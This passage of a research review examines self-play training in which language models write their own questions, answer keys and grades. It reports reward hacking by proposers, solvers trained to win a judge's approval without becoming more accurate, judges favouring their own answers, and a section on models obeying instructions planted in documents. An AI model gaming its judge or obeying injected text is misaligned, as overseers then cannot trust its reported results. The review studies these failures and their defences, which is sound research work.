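- *Round three*: count the sequences of positive integers in which k times the kth term is always a perfect square. There are infinitely many for every length, so the question's next condition, that the count be a multiple of 100, makes no sense.
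- *Round five*: find a "super-divisible" number n, meaning that Euler's totient of n (the count of numbers up to n that share no factor with it) leaves a prime remainder when divided by any divisor of n. Every number has 1 as a divisor, and dividing by 1 leaves 0, which isn't prime.

Another question from round one has an answer, but nobody could realistically calculate it. A sequence starts at 1, and each new term is the previous term squared plus itself, giving 1, 2, 6, 42, 1806 and so on. The task is to find the number of divisors of the 2,023rd term, which has more than 10^600 digits. The first five terms have 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 divisors, which suggests 2^2022 for the 2,023rd. But the pattern breaks at the sixth term, which has 64 divisors instead of 32, and the 2,023rd term must have more than 2^2022. If most of a solver's responses extended the pattern, the vote would make 2^2022 the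 answer key.

Such examples can't show how common the problem is. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, found that invalid questions became more common over successive rounds, and that filtering by answer consistency increased their share of the training data. Their method, R-Quest, trains the solver to reject invalid questions, then uses the solver's judgments to reward the proposer and filter the data. It also rewards new questions. R-Quest scored highest in its tenth and final round, 17.3 points above R-Zero. This suggests that poor question quality and a lack of variety cause much of R-Zero's decline, but a valid question can still have a false answer key.

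The same weakness appears in Self-Questioning Language Models, where Chen and colleagues use a simpler reward. For arithmetic and algebra, the solver answers each question four times. The proposer earns 1 if the most common answer appears two or three times, and 0 if all four answers match or all differ.

One question from the 20th training step was 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which is about 235.69. In the printed response, the solver truncated the quotient, 3.69, to 3 and answered 235. The question doesn't say how to handle fractions, so some attempts might truncate, others might round, and others might keep the decimals. That disagreement would earn the proposer a reward without making the arithmetic any harder, and if truncation were the most common choice, 235 would become the answer key. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't check whether the questions are reasonable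 and could reinforce a consistent mistake.

Their results also suggest that the choice of questions mattered less than the headline gains imply. With a proposer that never changed, accuracy on multiplication still rose from 79% to 93%, compared with 95% when the proposer was updated every five steps. On linear equations, rewarding the solver only for putting its answer in the right format raised accuracy from 44% to 55%, about 70% of the gain from full self-play. Each reported accuracy is the run's best on the test set during 100 steps, so it would not show a later decline.

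### Repetition behind varied wording

Asking a model for variety doesn't reliably produce it. Chen and colleagues had the proposer write 6,400 arithmetic questions before training, in groups of 16, and instructed it to cover a wide range of difficulty. These questions were less varied than questions written one at a time during training, and the solver learned less from them.

R-Zero's repetition penalty has two gaps, according to Li, He and colleagues. It compares questions only within the current batch, so the proposer can reuse questions from earlier rounds. It also compares only their wording. In one example, a question about arranging the letters of MATHEMATICS with no two vowels adjacent appears three times with different openings. They call the result a *diversity illusion*.

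Reuse was measured by having GPT-4o compare each new question with the three most similar ones from earlier rounds. The share it marked as duplicates rose from 71% to 84% over R-Zero's run, even as the repetition penalty fell. GPT-4o was instructed to count two questions as duplicates if they used the same core technique, and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt. The percentages are therefore probably too high as estimates of true copying, but the upward trend is still informative.

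R-Diverse adds a memory of past questions and penalises new ones that resemble them. It compares questions by their method of solution instead of their wording. A separate coding model translates each question into a short Python program, and another model converts the program into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Questions whose programs have similar numbers count as similar. With these changes, the duplicate share fell from 59% to 53%, and the 4B model's mathematics score rose in every round, reaching 52.6 in the fifth. Removing the memory penalty lowered the final score to 49.6, and removing the program-based comparison lowered it to 50.5.

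R-Diverse makes the questions more varied, but it still takes its answer keys from a majority vote and doesn't check whether they are correct. It doesn't run the programs to obtain answers, and it instructs the coding model to infer the most likely intended meaning of a flawed question instead of complaining about it. In one printed question, a mayor gives each of 20 houses "a unique color" from a palette of ten, which is impossible if taken literally, but the analysis treats it as an ordinary colouring problem. R-Diverse's sustained gains do suggest that repetition caused much of R-Zero's decline.

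### Adding a judge of the questions

Bailey and colleagues studied question quality in a setting where false keys weren't the problem, because their solver writes proofs in the formal language Lean, whose compiler checks each one. The goal is to prove as many of 3,323 target theorems as possible. For each unsolved target, a proposer writes a simpler related theorem. The proposer's reward is higher for theorems that the solver proves in only a few of its attempts. The reward is zero if every attempt fails or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch.

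The proposer still found a shortcut. Over a long run, more than 80% of its theorems had conclusions that joined alternatives with "or", compared with under 10% of the targets, and its conclusions grew to nearly ten times as long as those in the targets, on average. A proof of any one alternative proves the whole statement, so such a theorem can be true and look complicated while teaching the solver little about the target.

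To prevent this, the researchers added a third role, the *Guide*, played by a frozen copy of the same base model. It scores each theorem from 0 to 5 for relevance to its target, with extra points for a simple conclusion and no unnecessary assumptions. A theorem with a very complicated conclusion scores 0. Training multiplies this score by the difficulty reward, so a theorem has to do well on both. The Guide judges only relevance and form, and the Lean compiler checks the proofs. The researchers also read theorems from a long trial run and adjusted the Guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found.

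With the Guide, the proposer's theorems kept roughly the length and structure of the targets, and the solver stayed ahead of the version without the Guide throughout training. The advantage was modest. Bailey and colleagues estimate from fitted curves that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it, and they advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. Training without the Guide still worked much better than training on the targets alone. Poor questions seem mostly to waste computation when a reliable checker marks the answers.

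They can do more damage when the key comes from a vote. In *RISE*, Xu, Miao and colleagues (2026) train image-reading models on questions that the models write about unlabelled pictures. Without quality control, the share of questions that were valid and had correct answers fell below 10%. Many asked for estimates of quantities or physical values that can't be determined from a single image. Xu and colleagues interpret such questions as a shortcut to reward, because the solver's guesses scatter and bring agreement close to the 50% that earns the most.

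RISE's remedy is a *supervisor* that decides whether each question is clear and answerable from the image. Before the solver trains, the supervisor also decides whether the voted key is correct, and RISE discards any question that fails either check. The proposer earns up to 0.5 for difficulty, 0.2 for a valid question, and up to 0.2 for using a neglected skill. Without the skill bonus, an invalid question with 50% agreement earns 0.5, more than the 0.4 for a valid question with 80% agreement. The proposer can therefore still gain by writing invalid questions, and RISE depends on the supervisor to keep them out of the solver's training.

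The supervisor made a large difference with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Without it, switching between proposer and solver every five steps raised the average score from 48.2 to 50.4, but the score collapsed to 44.9 by step 60. With the supervisor, the score reached 51.7, and the full method, which also balances skills, reached 52.3. When the roles switched every 20 steps, the version without a supervisor still scored 50.0 at the end, so the collapse depended on rapid switching as well as poor questions.

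Unlike Bailey and colleagues' Guide, this supervisor judges whether answers are true, but it is the current solver with a different prompt. Xu and colleagues compared its decisions with those of Qwen3.5-Plus, another Qwen model. The supervisor rejected about 90% of the samples that Qwen3.5-Plus labelled faulty, and about 70% of the samples it rejected had that label. If half of 100 candidates were faulty, it would let through about five bad samples and 31 good ones, a much better mix than the original. But it would probably approve an answer key based on its own misreading, such as taking "at most" to mean "below".

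## Claims that no program can check

A program can compare an answer with a key, but running code can't produce the key for a question about a patient's diagnosis or the date of a battle. For such questions, developers usually either ask a model whether an answer looks right, as RISE does with its supervisor, or have a model take the key from a document. A model that judges an answer without seeing a key is called a *reference-free judge*.

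### Training for a judge's approval

To measure how such a judge fails, a researcher needs questions with known answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and hid the answers from both solver and judge. Qwen3-4B played both roles. Each round of training had three steps:

1. The solver wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, with a short explanation for each.
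2. The same model, as judge, read the question, answer and explanation and gave a score between 0 and 1. A score of at least 0.5 counted as acceptance.
3. Training paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question and made the accepted ones more probable.

Zhou then compared the solver's final answers to 1,319 separate test questions with the true answers. This held-out audit played no part in training.

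Zhou made the solver answer in a fixed format, without its usual step-by-step reasoning, to get many wrong answers. When allowed to reason, Qwen3 models of various sizes got 76% to 88% of the problems right.

Averaged over three runs, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. Extending the training to five rounds didn't close the gap.

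In a control experiment, Zhou kept the same questions and training method but preferred answers that matched the true answer, regardless of the judge's verdict. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than one. Using the judge's approval as a reward therefore caused the inflation.

Training barely changed the number of wrong answers the solver gave, but it changed the wrong answers themselves. The original, untrained judge accepted 89% of them, up from 65% before training. The ones it accepted were shorter than before and neatly laid out, with faulty arithmetic.

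The inflation doesn't happen in every run. With Gemma-3-12B in both roles, the judge's pass rate jumped in three of five runs and stayed roughly level in the other two. People wrote all the GSM8K questions, so these experiments leave out the badly posed questions a proposer might add.

### How far approval can exceed accuracy

Two error rates describe a judge. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and the *false-negative rate* (FNR) is the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge's pass rate combines the correct answers it accepts with the wrong ones it accepts:

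pass rate = accuracy · (1 − FNR) + (1 − accuracy) · FPR

Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives the gap:

gap = (1 − accuracy) · FPR − accuracy · FNR

In one of Zhou's runs, the judge started with a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.651 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.036. With accuracy at 0.209, the gap was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.51. Training raised the FPR to 0.906 and left the other quantities almost unchanged, which widened the gap to about 0.72. The gap averaged 0.735 over three runs.

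The false positive rate can't exceed 1 and the false negative rate can't fall below 0, so the gap is at most 1 − accuracy. This bound holds for any judge, because no pass rate can exceed 100%. No experiment could therefore falsify it, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The experiments do show how close to the bound training can bring the gap.

| Setting | Starting accuracy | Ceiling | Gap after training |
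|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning allowed | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

When a solver is usually right, there are few wrong answers for the judge to accept. The risk of accepting wrong answers is greatest when questions are at the limit of the solver's ability, which is the level of difficulty self-play proposers are meant to maintain. If half the solver's answers were wrong, the judge's pass rate could exceed the solver's accuracy by as much as 0.5.

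A developer can produce the same inflation without any training by picking the answers that a judge approves. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then judged them. With one program per problem, its approval rate exceeded the true pass rate on hidden tests by 0.20. When it chose among 16, this gap grew to 0.588, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The gap also depended heavily on the judge's instructions. On the same programs, Llama-3.1-8B's gap was −0.106 under a strict prompt and +0.722 under a lenient one.

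### Adding more judges

Asking several different models may not solve the problem. Zhou had other judges, none of which had taken part in the training, grade the 4B solver's wrong answers from before and after it. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of the earlier answers and 57% of the later ones, Gemma-3-12B accepted 76% and 92%, and the larger Qwen3-14B accepted 57% and 77%.

A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma that passed an answer only if all three accepted it still passed 55% of the later wrong answers in one run, and an average of 65% across three runs. That is more than three unrelated judges would pass, because the model families tend to accept the same errors. Training the solver to satisfy the whole panel left accuracy unchanged but raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. For Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, the share rose from 56% to 85%.

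Zhou explains this with a simple model in which every judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks. If one more vote to accept can never turn a panel's pass into a fail, then making an answer more plausible makes the panel more likely to pass it, whether the rule requires one vote, a majority or all of them. The argument depends on all the judges using the same scale of plausibility, so it doesn't apply to a judge that does the calculation itself.

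### Committing to an answer first

The judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in a 128-question sample when it was told to solve each problem independently and to reject when uncertain. Zhou then required the judge to write its own answer before comparing, and counted the solver's answer as accepted only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the solver's answer throughout. A Llama judge with the same requirement accepted about 3.5% of wrong answers.

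Completely hiding the solver's answer worked equally well. On the full test set, the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

The *independence bound* explains why. Suppose the judge reaches its own answer without any influence from the solver's, and accepts only an exact match. It can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. That can't be more likely than making any mistake at all, so

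FPR ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

where accuracy refers to the questions that the solver got wrong. Qwen3-4B solved these problems correctly 93% of the time, so an independent judge should accept at most 7% of wrong answers. The judge that Zhou had merely told to recompute accepted ten times as many. Its verdicts must have leaned on the answer in front of it.

Zhou attributes the improvement to the order of the steps, but more room for reasoning may also have contributed. The same 4B model answered about 20% of the questions correctly as a solver with its reasoning suppressed, and 93% as a judge that solved them itself. In the Gemma experiment, the model that solved the problems blind had reasoning switched on and a 2,048-token limit, while the judge that scored answers it was shown had a 256-token limit. The results strongly support having the judge solve the problem, but they are weaker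 evidence that order alone makes the difference.

The method also remained reliable as a training reward. When acceptance depended on the judge's blind solution, the method accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers across three runs. The new reward prevented the inflation but left the solver's accuracy about the same.

Having the judge commit to its own solution first works only if the judge can do the task. In the coding experiment, this cut the 8B judge's gap from 0.378 to 0.227, but the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637 for the 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The answers must also be ones a program can compare, such as numbers. Comparing two written diagnoses requires another judgement, which has the same weaknesses.

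### Why a stable misconception survives

The judge must also make different mistakes from the solver. Zhou acknowledges that strongly correlated errors would loosen the bound, and a stable misconception is the extreme case of such correlation.

A model that misreads the earlier "at most 7" question on 92% of attempts will usually answer 1 instead of 3 as solver. As judge, it writes its own answer before it sees the solver's, and on 92% of attempts it also writes 1. When the two match, it accepts the wrong answer. The bound still holds, but the judge's accuracy on this question is at most 8%, so the bound allows a false-positive rate of 92% or more.

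An average false-positive rate can hide this. Suppose a solver gives 1,000 wrong answers, of which 50 come from the misreading. A judge with the same misreading accepts about 46 of those 50. If it rejects all the others, its false-positive rate is 4.6%, below a 7% ceiling, even though it accepts nearly every instance of the one error that training would reinforce. Having the judge commit to its own answer first keeps the solver's answer from influencing it, but doesn't remove errors that both models learned.

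### Facts from outside the model

A document can supply information that the model lacks. If the model has a date wrong, taking a vote among its answers or solving the question repeatedly won't correct it, but a history book might. This works only if the model follows the text when it conflicts with the model's own answer.

Current models mostly repeat a false answer when the prompt contains one. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 factual questions, each preceded by a sentence that gave a false answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. The same readiness to follow the prompt also lets a true document correct a model's mistakes.

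When the models had first stated their own answer, Claude followed the text only 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. They were most likely to keep their own answers on well-known facts. Answering first protects a judge from a plausible wrong answer, but it also makes a model less likely to accept a correction from a document. A developer who wants answer keys based on documents would do better to have the model read the passage before asking for its answer.

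A model writing from a text can still replace what the text says with what it believes. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* that nine open models turned altered facts into sentences almost as faithfully as true ones, with a difference of 0.05 on a five-point scale. But Llama 4 Scout, given data that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, wrote the correct year, 1620. The model's belief was right in this case, but the same substitution with a false belief would put the model's own mistake into an answer key that supposedly came from the source.

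The belief can also affect marking if a model does it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the keys to factual questions with wrong answers and told model judges to grade by the new keys. On science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the new key was a random answer of the same type, and from 99.1% to 77.1% when it was a plausible one. The judges often rejected answers that plainly matched the key. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with what the judge already believed. GPT-5 lost only about two points with the random keys, so newer judges may largely avoid the problem. If the answers are short, a program can match them to the key instead, which avoids the problem entirely.

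### Hiding the document from the solver

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, built self-play around documents in this way. One model plays both roles:

1. The proposer reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question and its key. The question is either multiple-choice or has a short answer, such as a number or a name.
2. The solver answers the question eight times without seeing the passage.
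3. A program compares each answer with the key.
4. Training rewards the solver for each match, and rewards the proposer most when half the answers match.

If the solver could see the passage, many questions would only test reading. Hiding the passage also means that the key and the answer come from different sources, the text and the solver's memory. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that the Moon is 4,000 km across, and the passage gives 3,475 km. The proposer copies 3,475 as the key, the solver answers 4,000, and the program marks it wrong. In R-Zero, a vote among the solver's answers would have made 4,000 the key.

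As in R-Zero, though, the proposer has little reason to look for such mistakes. Its reward depends on p, the share of answers that match the key:

reward = exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² / 0.02)

At p = 0.5 the reward is 1. If the solver gives the same wrong answer 92% of the time, p is 0.08 when the key is right and 0.92 when the key repeats the error, and the reward is about 0.21 in both cases. Even when a question with a correct key is accepted, the solver can learn from it only if at least one attempt succeeds. With an 8% chance of success per attempt, that happens in about half of all sets of eight attempts.

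SPICE raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on eleven benchmarks from 35.8% to 44.9%, compared with 39.5% for R-Zero. In a separate comparison, SPICE reached 43.9% with documents and 40.7% without. The documents helped, but benchmark scores don't measure how many of the answer keys were correct. *WIST* (2026) uses the same arrangement with web pages and adds a filter for questions whose answers a program can verify.

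Liu and colleagues argue that documents ensure factual accuracy throughout the loop. Their argument is convincing for facts the proposer copies but less so for answers it works out. They instruct the proposer to avoid single, directly stated facts and to combine at least three pieces of information. Early in training, the proposer used a passage about the solar system to ask for the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. Later, it used the same passage to write a problem about a planet whose moon is 3,475 km across and orbits at 374,000 km, and whose star is as wide as the Sun. The problem asks how far away the star is if it looks the same size as the moon.

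The key is 149,600,000 km, the Earth–Sun distance in the passage. This is correct because 374,000 × 1,391,000 ÷ 3,475 is about 149.7 million. But the proposer had to apply the rule that apparent size depends on width divided by distance. A proposer that got this rule wrong would write a false key, even though the numbers in it were true. Likewise, a model given a document that lists prices can still misread "at most 7" as "below 7".

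### Which parts of a document become questions

A document can correct a misconception only if a question draws on the relevant passage. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues, 2026) traced which parts of a text supported the questions that models wrote about it, using thousands of questions on each of three collections, including medical records and research papers. The questions eventually drew on 75% to 94% of the text, but nearly all of that coverage came early. Later questions kept returning to the same passages, and five different styles of prompt produced questions about many of the same passages.

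Appearance influenced which passages the questions covered. When a banner above an unremarkable paragraph labeled it the most important passage, the share of questions about that paragraph rose from 25.2% to 36.3%. Stray web code had a much larger effect. When the researchers scattered a fragment of it through the documents, between 53% and 85% of the questions were about the fragment, depending on the collection. Assigning each question to a sentence in advance cut that to between 17% and 53%. However, questions about single sentences can miss connections between distant parts of a document.

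Training the proposer doesn't necessarily make its questions cover more of the source text. *CasePlay* (2026) applied the SPICE method to 4,281 medical case reports, and the questions soon stopped covering new material at about a third of the text. Extracting up to four clinical points from each report and assigning questions to them in turn raised coverage to 42%.

Difficulty was a poor guide to quality there as well. Among SPICE's questions that the solver answered correctly half the time, 31.3% scored 0.6 or lower on a quality rubric. Training on the better questions raised average accuracy from 63.1% to 64.3%, while training on a random selection raised it to 63.5%. The rubric covers how many clues a question combines, how much reasoning it needs and how good the wrong options are, so a question with a wrong answer key could score well on all three.

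### Text that acts as an instruction

Documents can also contain sentences that look like commands, such as a template for refusing requests or a copied set of rules. Alimaskina and colleagues inserted 17 kinds of instruction into the middle of passages and had six models write and answer questions about those passages. On average, 87.7% of the answers followed the inserted instruction. A pipeline that trains a model on its own answers would include those responses in the training data.

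Larger models weren't safer. When a request for a summary conflicted with an instruction not to summarise, Qwen3-1.7B obeyed the conflicting instruction 26% of the time, the 4B version 74% and the 32B version 95%. The researchers suggest that the smallest model stayed on task mainly because it couldn't carry out that instruction.

Removing suspicious text before either model read it helped considerably. A simple filter that deletes sentences containing certain phrases or patterns cut the average to 12.6% and kept essentially all the legitimate text. A trained classifier cut it to 22.0% but removed 7% of the legitimate text. Asking a language model to find the intruding passages left the average at 66.3%.

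The phrase filter is a partial fix. About one answer in eight still followed the instruction, and a fixed list might miss an instruction in unfamiliar wording. The filter also doesn't catch ordinary false statements, which contain no command to detect.

### Supported by the text, but not necessarily true

Checks on document-based answer keys usually test whether the passage supports the answer. For *K2-V2* (2025), an open language model, a smaller model wrote question-answer pairs for web pages, and another model judged whether the page fully supported each pair. The average score across 8,000 pages was above 95%. This is useful evidence against invented answers, but a pair copied faithfully from a mistaken page would also get full marks.

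The risk is greater if a model wrote the text that the answer key comes from. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a judge model found factual errors in 15% of documents in one model-written collection and 9% in another. Both rates were higher than for real documents. An answer key taken from such a text can return a model's own error to it while appearing to come from an outside source.

Questions that a model writes from good sources can still contain mistakes. The training data for Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues' *MeditronFO* (2026), a set of open medical models, includes 129,800 questions that a model wrote from clinical guidelines. A clinician rejected 10 of 60 items from an earlier version of the data, which also contained questions from other sources. Two judge models found only three of the six factual errors and one of the four fabrications.

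### Neither a document nor an exact answer

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) replaces the answer key with a rubric for tasks that have a source but no single correct response. A frozen copy of the original model reads the document, lists criteria for a good response, and marks each one as met or not met. The solver has to search for the information. Over three rounds, Qwen2.5-7B's average on eight open-ended benchmarks rose from 24.4 to 34.8, slightly above the 33.4 it reached with about 9,000 curated prompts. Another model scored the benchmark responses, so the result depends partly on that model's judgement.

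Kwan and colleagues had to block two shortcuts. Without a check that each task concerned its document, the proposer began to produce generic tasks. Without a penalty for length, the solver wrote longer and longer responses, which the judge tended to score more highly. They also found that the difficulty of writing good rubrics limited the method more than the difficulty of applying them. A frozen judge can't change along with the solver, but it still has every misconception of the original model when it writes the criteria.

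Forecasts can't be checked against a document, because the event hasn't happened, but they can still contradict one another. If a model gives a 70% chance that a bill will pass this year and a 50% chance that it won't, at least one number is wrong. A bill also can't be more likely to pass by March than by June. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) generates related questions of these kinds and uses a judge model to confirm that they have the intended relationship. People reviewed 150 cases and found none in which the judge had accepted a question with the wrong relationship.

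Consistency constraints, such as requiring the chances that an event will and won't happen to add up to 100%, catch some forecasting errors without an answer key. They can't show which of two conflicting forecasts is wrong, and a model can be consistently wrong. If it gives a bill a 90% chance of passing this year and a 10% chance of not passing, the forecasts meet the constraint even if the bill has no real prospect. The outcome can serve as an answer key once the year is over, but that is too late for a training run that needed it months earlier.

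Other claims have no outcome that will settle them. Historians can agree on every date in a war and still disagree about its main cause. A developer can check the parts that have an answer, such as dates, figures and quotations, against sources. Only people or a model can judge the rest, and people's judgements at least come from outside the model. A reference-free judge can still help sort drafts or flag possible problems for a person to examine. Using its approval as the training reward is much riskier, because Zhou could detect the inflation only by comparing the answers with a hidden key, and these claims don't have one.

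## Benchmarks written by the models they test

When a model takes a benchmark it wrote, the errors in the answer key tend to match its own mistakes, so the scores can mislead people who use them to choose between models.

Suppose a model writes 100 questions and an answer key with ten wrong answers. When it takes the test, it repeats those ten mistakes and scores 100%. A better model answers all 100 questions correctly and scores 90%. The benchmark ranks the two models in the wrong order, and the better model could raise its score only by giving the same wrong answers as the first.

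The example assumes that every question has one right answer, that a program compares each response with the key, that the better model shares none of the author's mistakes, and that the author repeats all ten of them exactly. The last assumption matters most. If the author's errors were all random slips, it would match only about 81 of its own keys, and the better model would score higher. If five were stable misconceptions and five were slips, the author would score about 90%, the same as the better model. The ranking flips once roughly half of the author's errors are stable. Human-written keys contain mistakes too, but there is less reason to expect those to favour one particular model.

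### Questions and keys

A model tested on a benchmark it wrote can gain from questions that suit it, an answer key that repeats its mistakes, and grading that favours its style. *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of the questions and the answer key on tests that need no judge.

Some tests are harder than others, so they first divide a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test. They call this relative performance, and define self-bias as

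self-bias = relative performance on the model's own benchmark − relative performance on a human-written one

If a model scores 60% on its own test and the reference models average 50%, its relative performance is 1.2. If it scores 77% on a human-written test where they average 70%, its relative performance there is 1.1. Its self-bias is the difference, 0.1.

Yuan and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each write a mathematics test and a language-understanding test. Each model then took all the tests, including its own. For comparison, the researchers used two human-written benchmarks, MATH and MMLU-Pro. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

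Some models did worse than expected on nearly every model-written test. A statistical check suggested that they had seen the human-written benchmark in training, which inflated their scores on it. This distorts the figures for individual models but not the averages, because the seven models were themselves the reference group. Their relative performance on the human-written benchmark therefore averages exactly 1, whatever they had seen in training. The 0.103 means that models scored about 10% above the group average on mathematics tests they had written themselves.

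To separate the causes, Yuan and colleagues had the model supply only one part of the benchmark at a time:

| What the model supplied | Bias in mathematics | Bias in language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wording (human questions rephrased, human keys) | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Questions (reworded and answered by o3-mini) | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Keys (for human questions) | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.103 | 0.058 |

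The answer keys account for 67% of the three separate effects combined in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. These shares are rough because the three effects add up to more than the total effect. The researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini in place of human annotators to measure the effect of the questions, so any mistakes it shares with a tested model would affect that measurement.

o3-mini marked about 12% of the original mathematics keys as wrong, ranging from 7% for QwQ-32B to 18% for Qwen-Plus. The 10% in the example above is therefore realistic for models of that generation.

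Yuan and colleagues also prove that writing its own key helps a model on average. Let p_i(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y to a question. It matches its own key with probability Σ p_i(y)², summed over all answers, and model j's key with probability Σ p_i(y)·p_j(y). With T models, the average match with a model's own key exceeds the average over all pairs of solver and key-writer by

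(1 / 2T²) · Σ (p_i(y) − p_j(y))², summed over all i, j and y

Squares can't be negative, so the average advantage is zero only if all the models answer alike. The formula doesn't include the true answer. The result holds on average but not for every model, since an erratic model can match a consistent model's keys more often than its own, as with random slips.

### Pooling several authors

Yuan and colleagues propose SILENCER, a method that combines tests written by several models. The models share their lists of topics, rephrase one another's questions, and review their answer keys after receiving the other models' answers. An algorithm then merges the tests. It gives more weight to tests whose scores correlate with those on the merged benchmark, and it recalculates the weights until they stabilize.

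In mathematics, the changes to individual questions and keys reduced self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Merging the tests with equal weights cut it to 0.022, and adjusting the weights cut it to 0.014. Over the same steps, the correlation between models' scores on the generated benchmark and on MATH rose from 0.79 to 0.84, then 0.92, then 0.94. Across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to about 0.01, and the correlation with human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

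Much of this improvement is probably dilution, since if five models contribute equally, each writes only a fifth of the test. Pooling can't remove a mistake that all the models share, and the weighting could even favour tests that contain it, because those tests agree with the majority.

### Writing the test and grading it

A text has no single correct translation, so a translation benchmark needs a judge instead of an answer key. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts per language in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written a text graded its translations from 1 to 6. The researchers converted the grades for each text into ranks.

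Every model came first on its own benchmark when ranks were averaged over the four languages. Claude's translations had an average rank of 1.12 on Claude's benchmark but came last on the other two, with 1.56 on Gemini's and 1.78 on GPT's. The one exception to this self-preference was in Kurdish, where Gemini ranked its own translations no better than the other two models did.

Xu and colleagues then examined test-writing and grading separately. They isolated test-writing by having an unrelated scoring model, MetricX-QE, grade the translations, and isolated grading by using texts written by people. The table shows how many places higher each model ranked on its own benchmark than on the other two.

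| The model's role | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Grades translations of human-written texts | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Does both | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

They conclude that the two biases compound, but only Claude's results clearly fit that claim. Adding the grading increased the bias for all three models, but Gemini and GPT showed more bias when they graded translations of human-written texts than when they did both jobs. The texts differ between these two conditions, so the results can't be compared exactly.

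The measure probably also overstates self-preference. With only three models, a judge that ranks itself higher pushes another model down, and the resulting gap counts as self-preference by that other model.

The bias in test-writing seems to come partly from repetitive texts. Xu and colleagues prompted the models for a range of topics, lengths and styles, but each model's texts were still more similar to one another than to the other models' texts. About 22% of Gemini's texts in Aymara and Bemba broke down into repeated phrases, and Gemini was somewhat better than the other models at translating these texts back into normal English.

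More varied texts helped only partly. Xu and colleagues compared the 50 most repetitive texts from each model with the 50 most varied. With the outside scorer, the varied texts reduced Gemini's advantage from 0.24 to 0.17 places and GPT's from 0.30 to 0.20, and they eliminated Claude's. When the models also did the grading, Claude's advantage fell only from 0.69 to 0.60, and GPT's barely changed.

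Self-bias was much smaller, at most 0.15 places, when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the models' greater fluency in English. A second experiment, with open-ended chatbot questions, supports that explanation for Gemini and Claude, which showed little self-bias in English or Korean and more in Bemba. GPT-4.1's self-bias was about 0.2 in all three languages.

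### Judges that favour their own answers

Models from 2026 still favour their own answers when grading. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote each. To separate self-preference from answer quality, they compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it.

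All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most biased, ranking its own answers about 1.7 on average while the other judges ranked them about 4.7. Removing the scoring criteria left the average bias almost unchanged, at 1.26 places, and showing the models' names reduced it by 0.09. The overall ranking was less affected by this bias. Claude Opus 5 came first even without its own votes, and leaving out every model's votes for itself would move GPT-5.6 Sol only from fourth to fifth. The physicians' review is incomplete, so it isn't yet clear which judges were closer to clinical opinion.

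Models can favor their own output even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judge models whether programs would pass particular tests, then compared the models' answers with the real results. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to have predicted a pass if it had written the program itself as if an unrelated model had. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 1.8. On a separate set of simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, only two of the twelve judges showed a statistically clear preference for their own responses.

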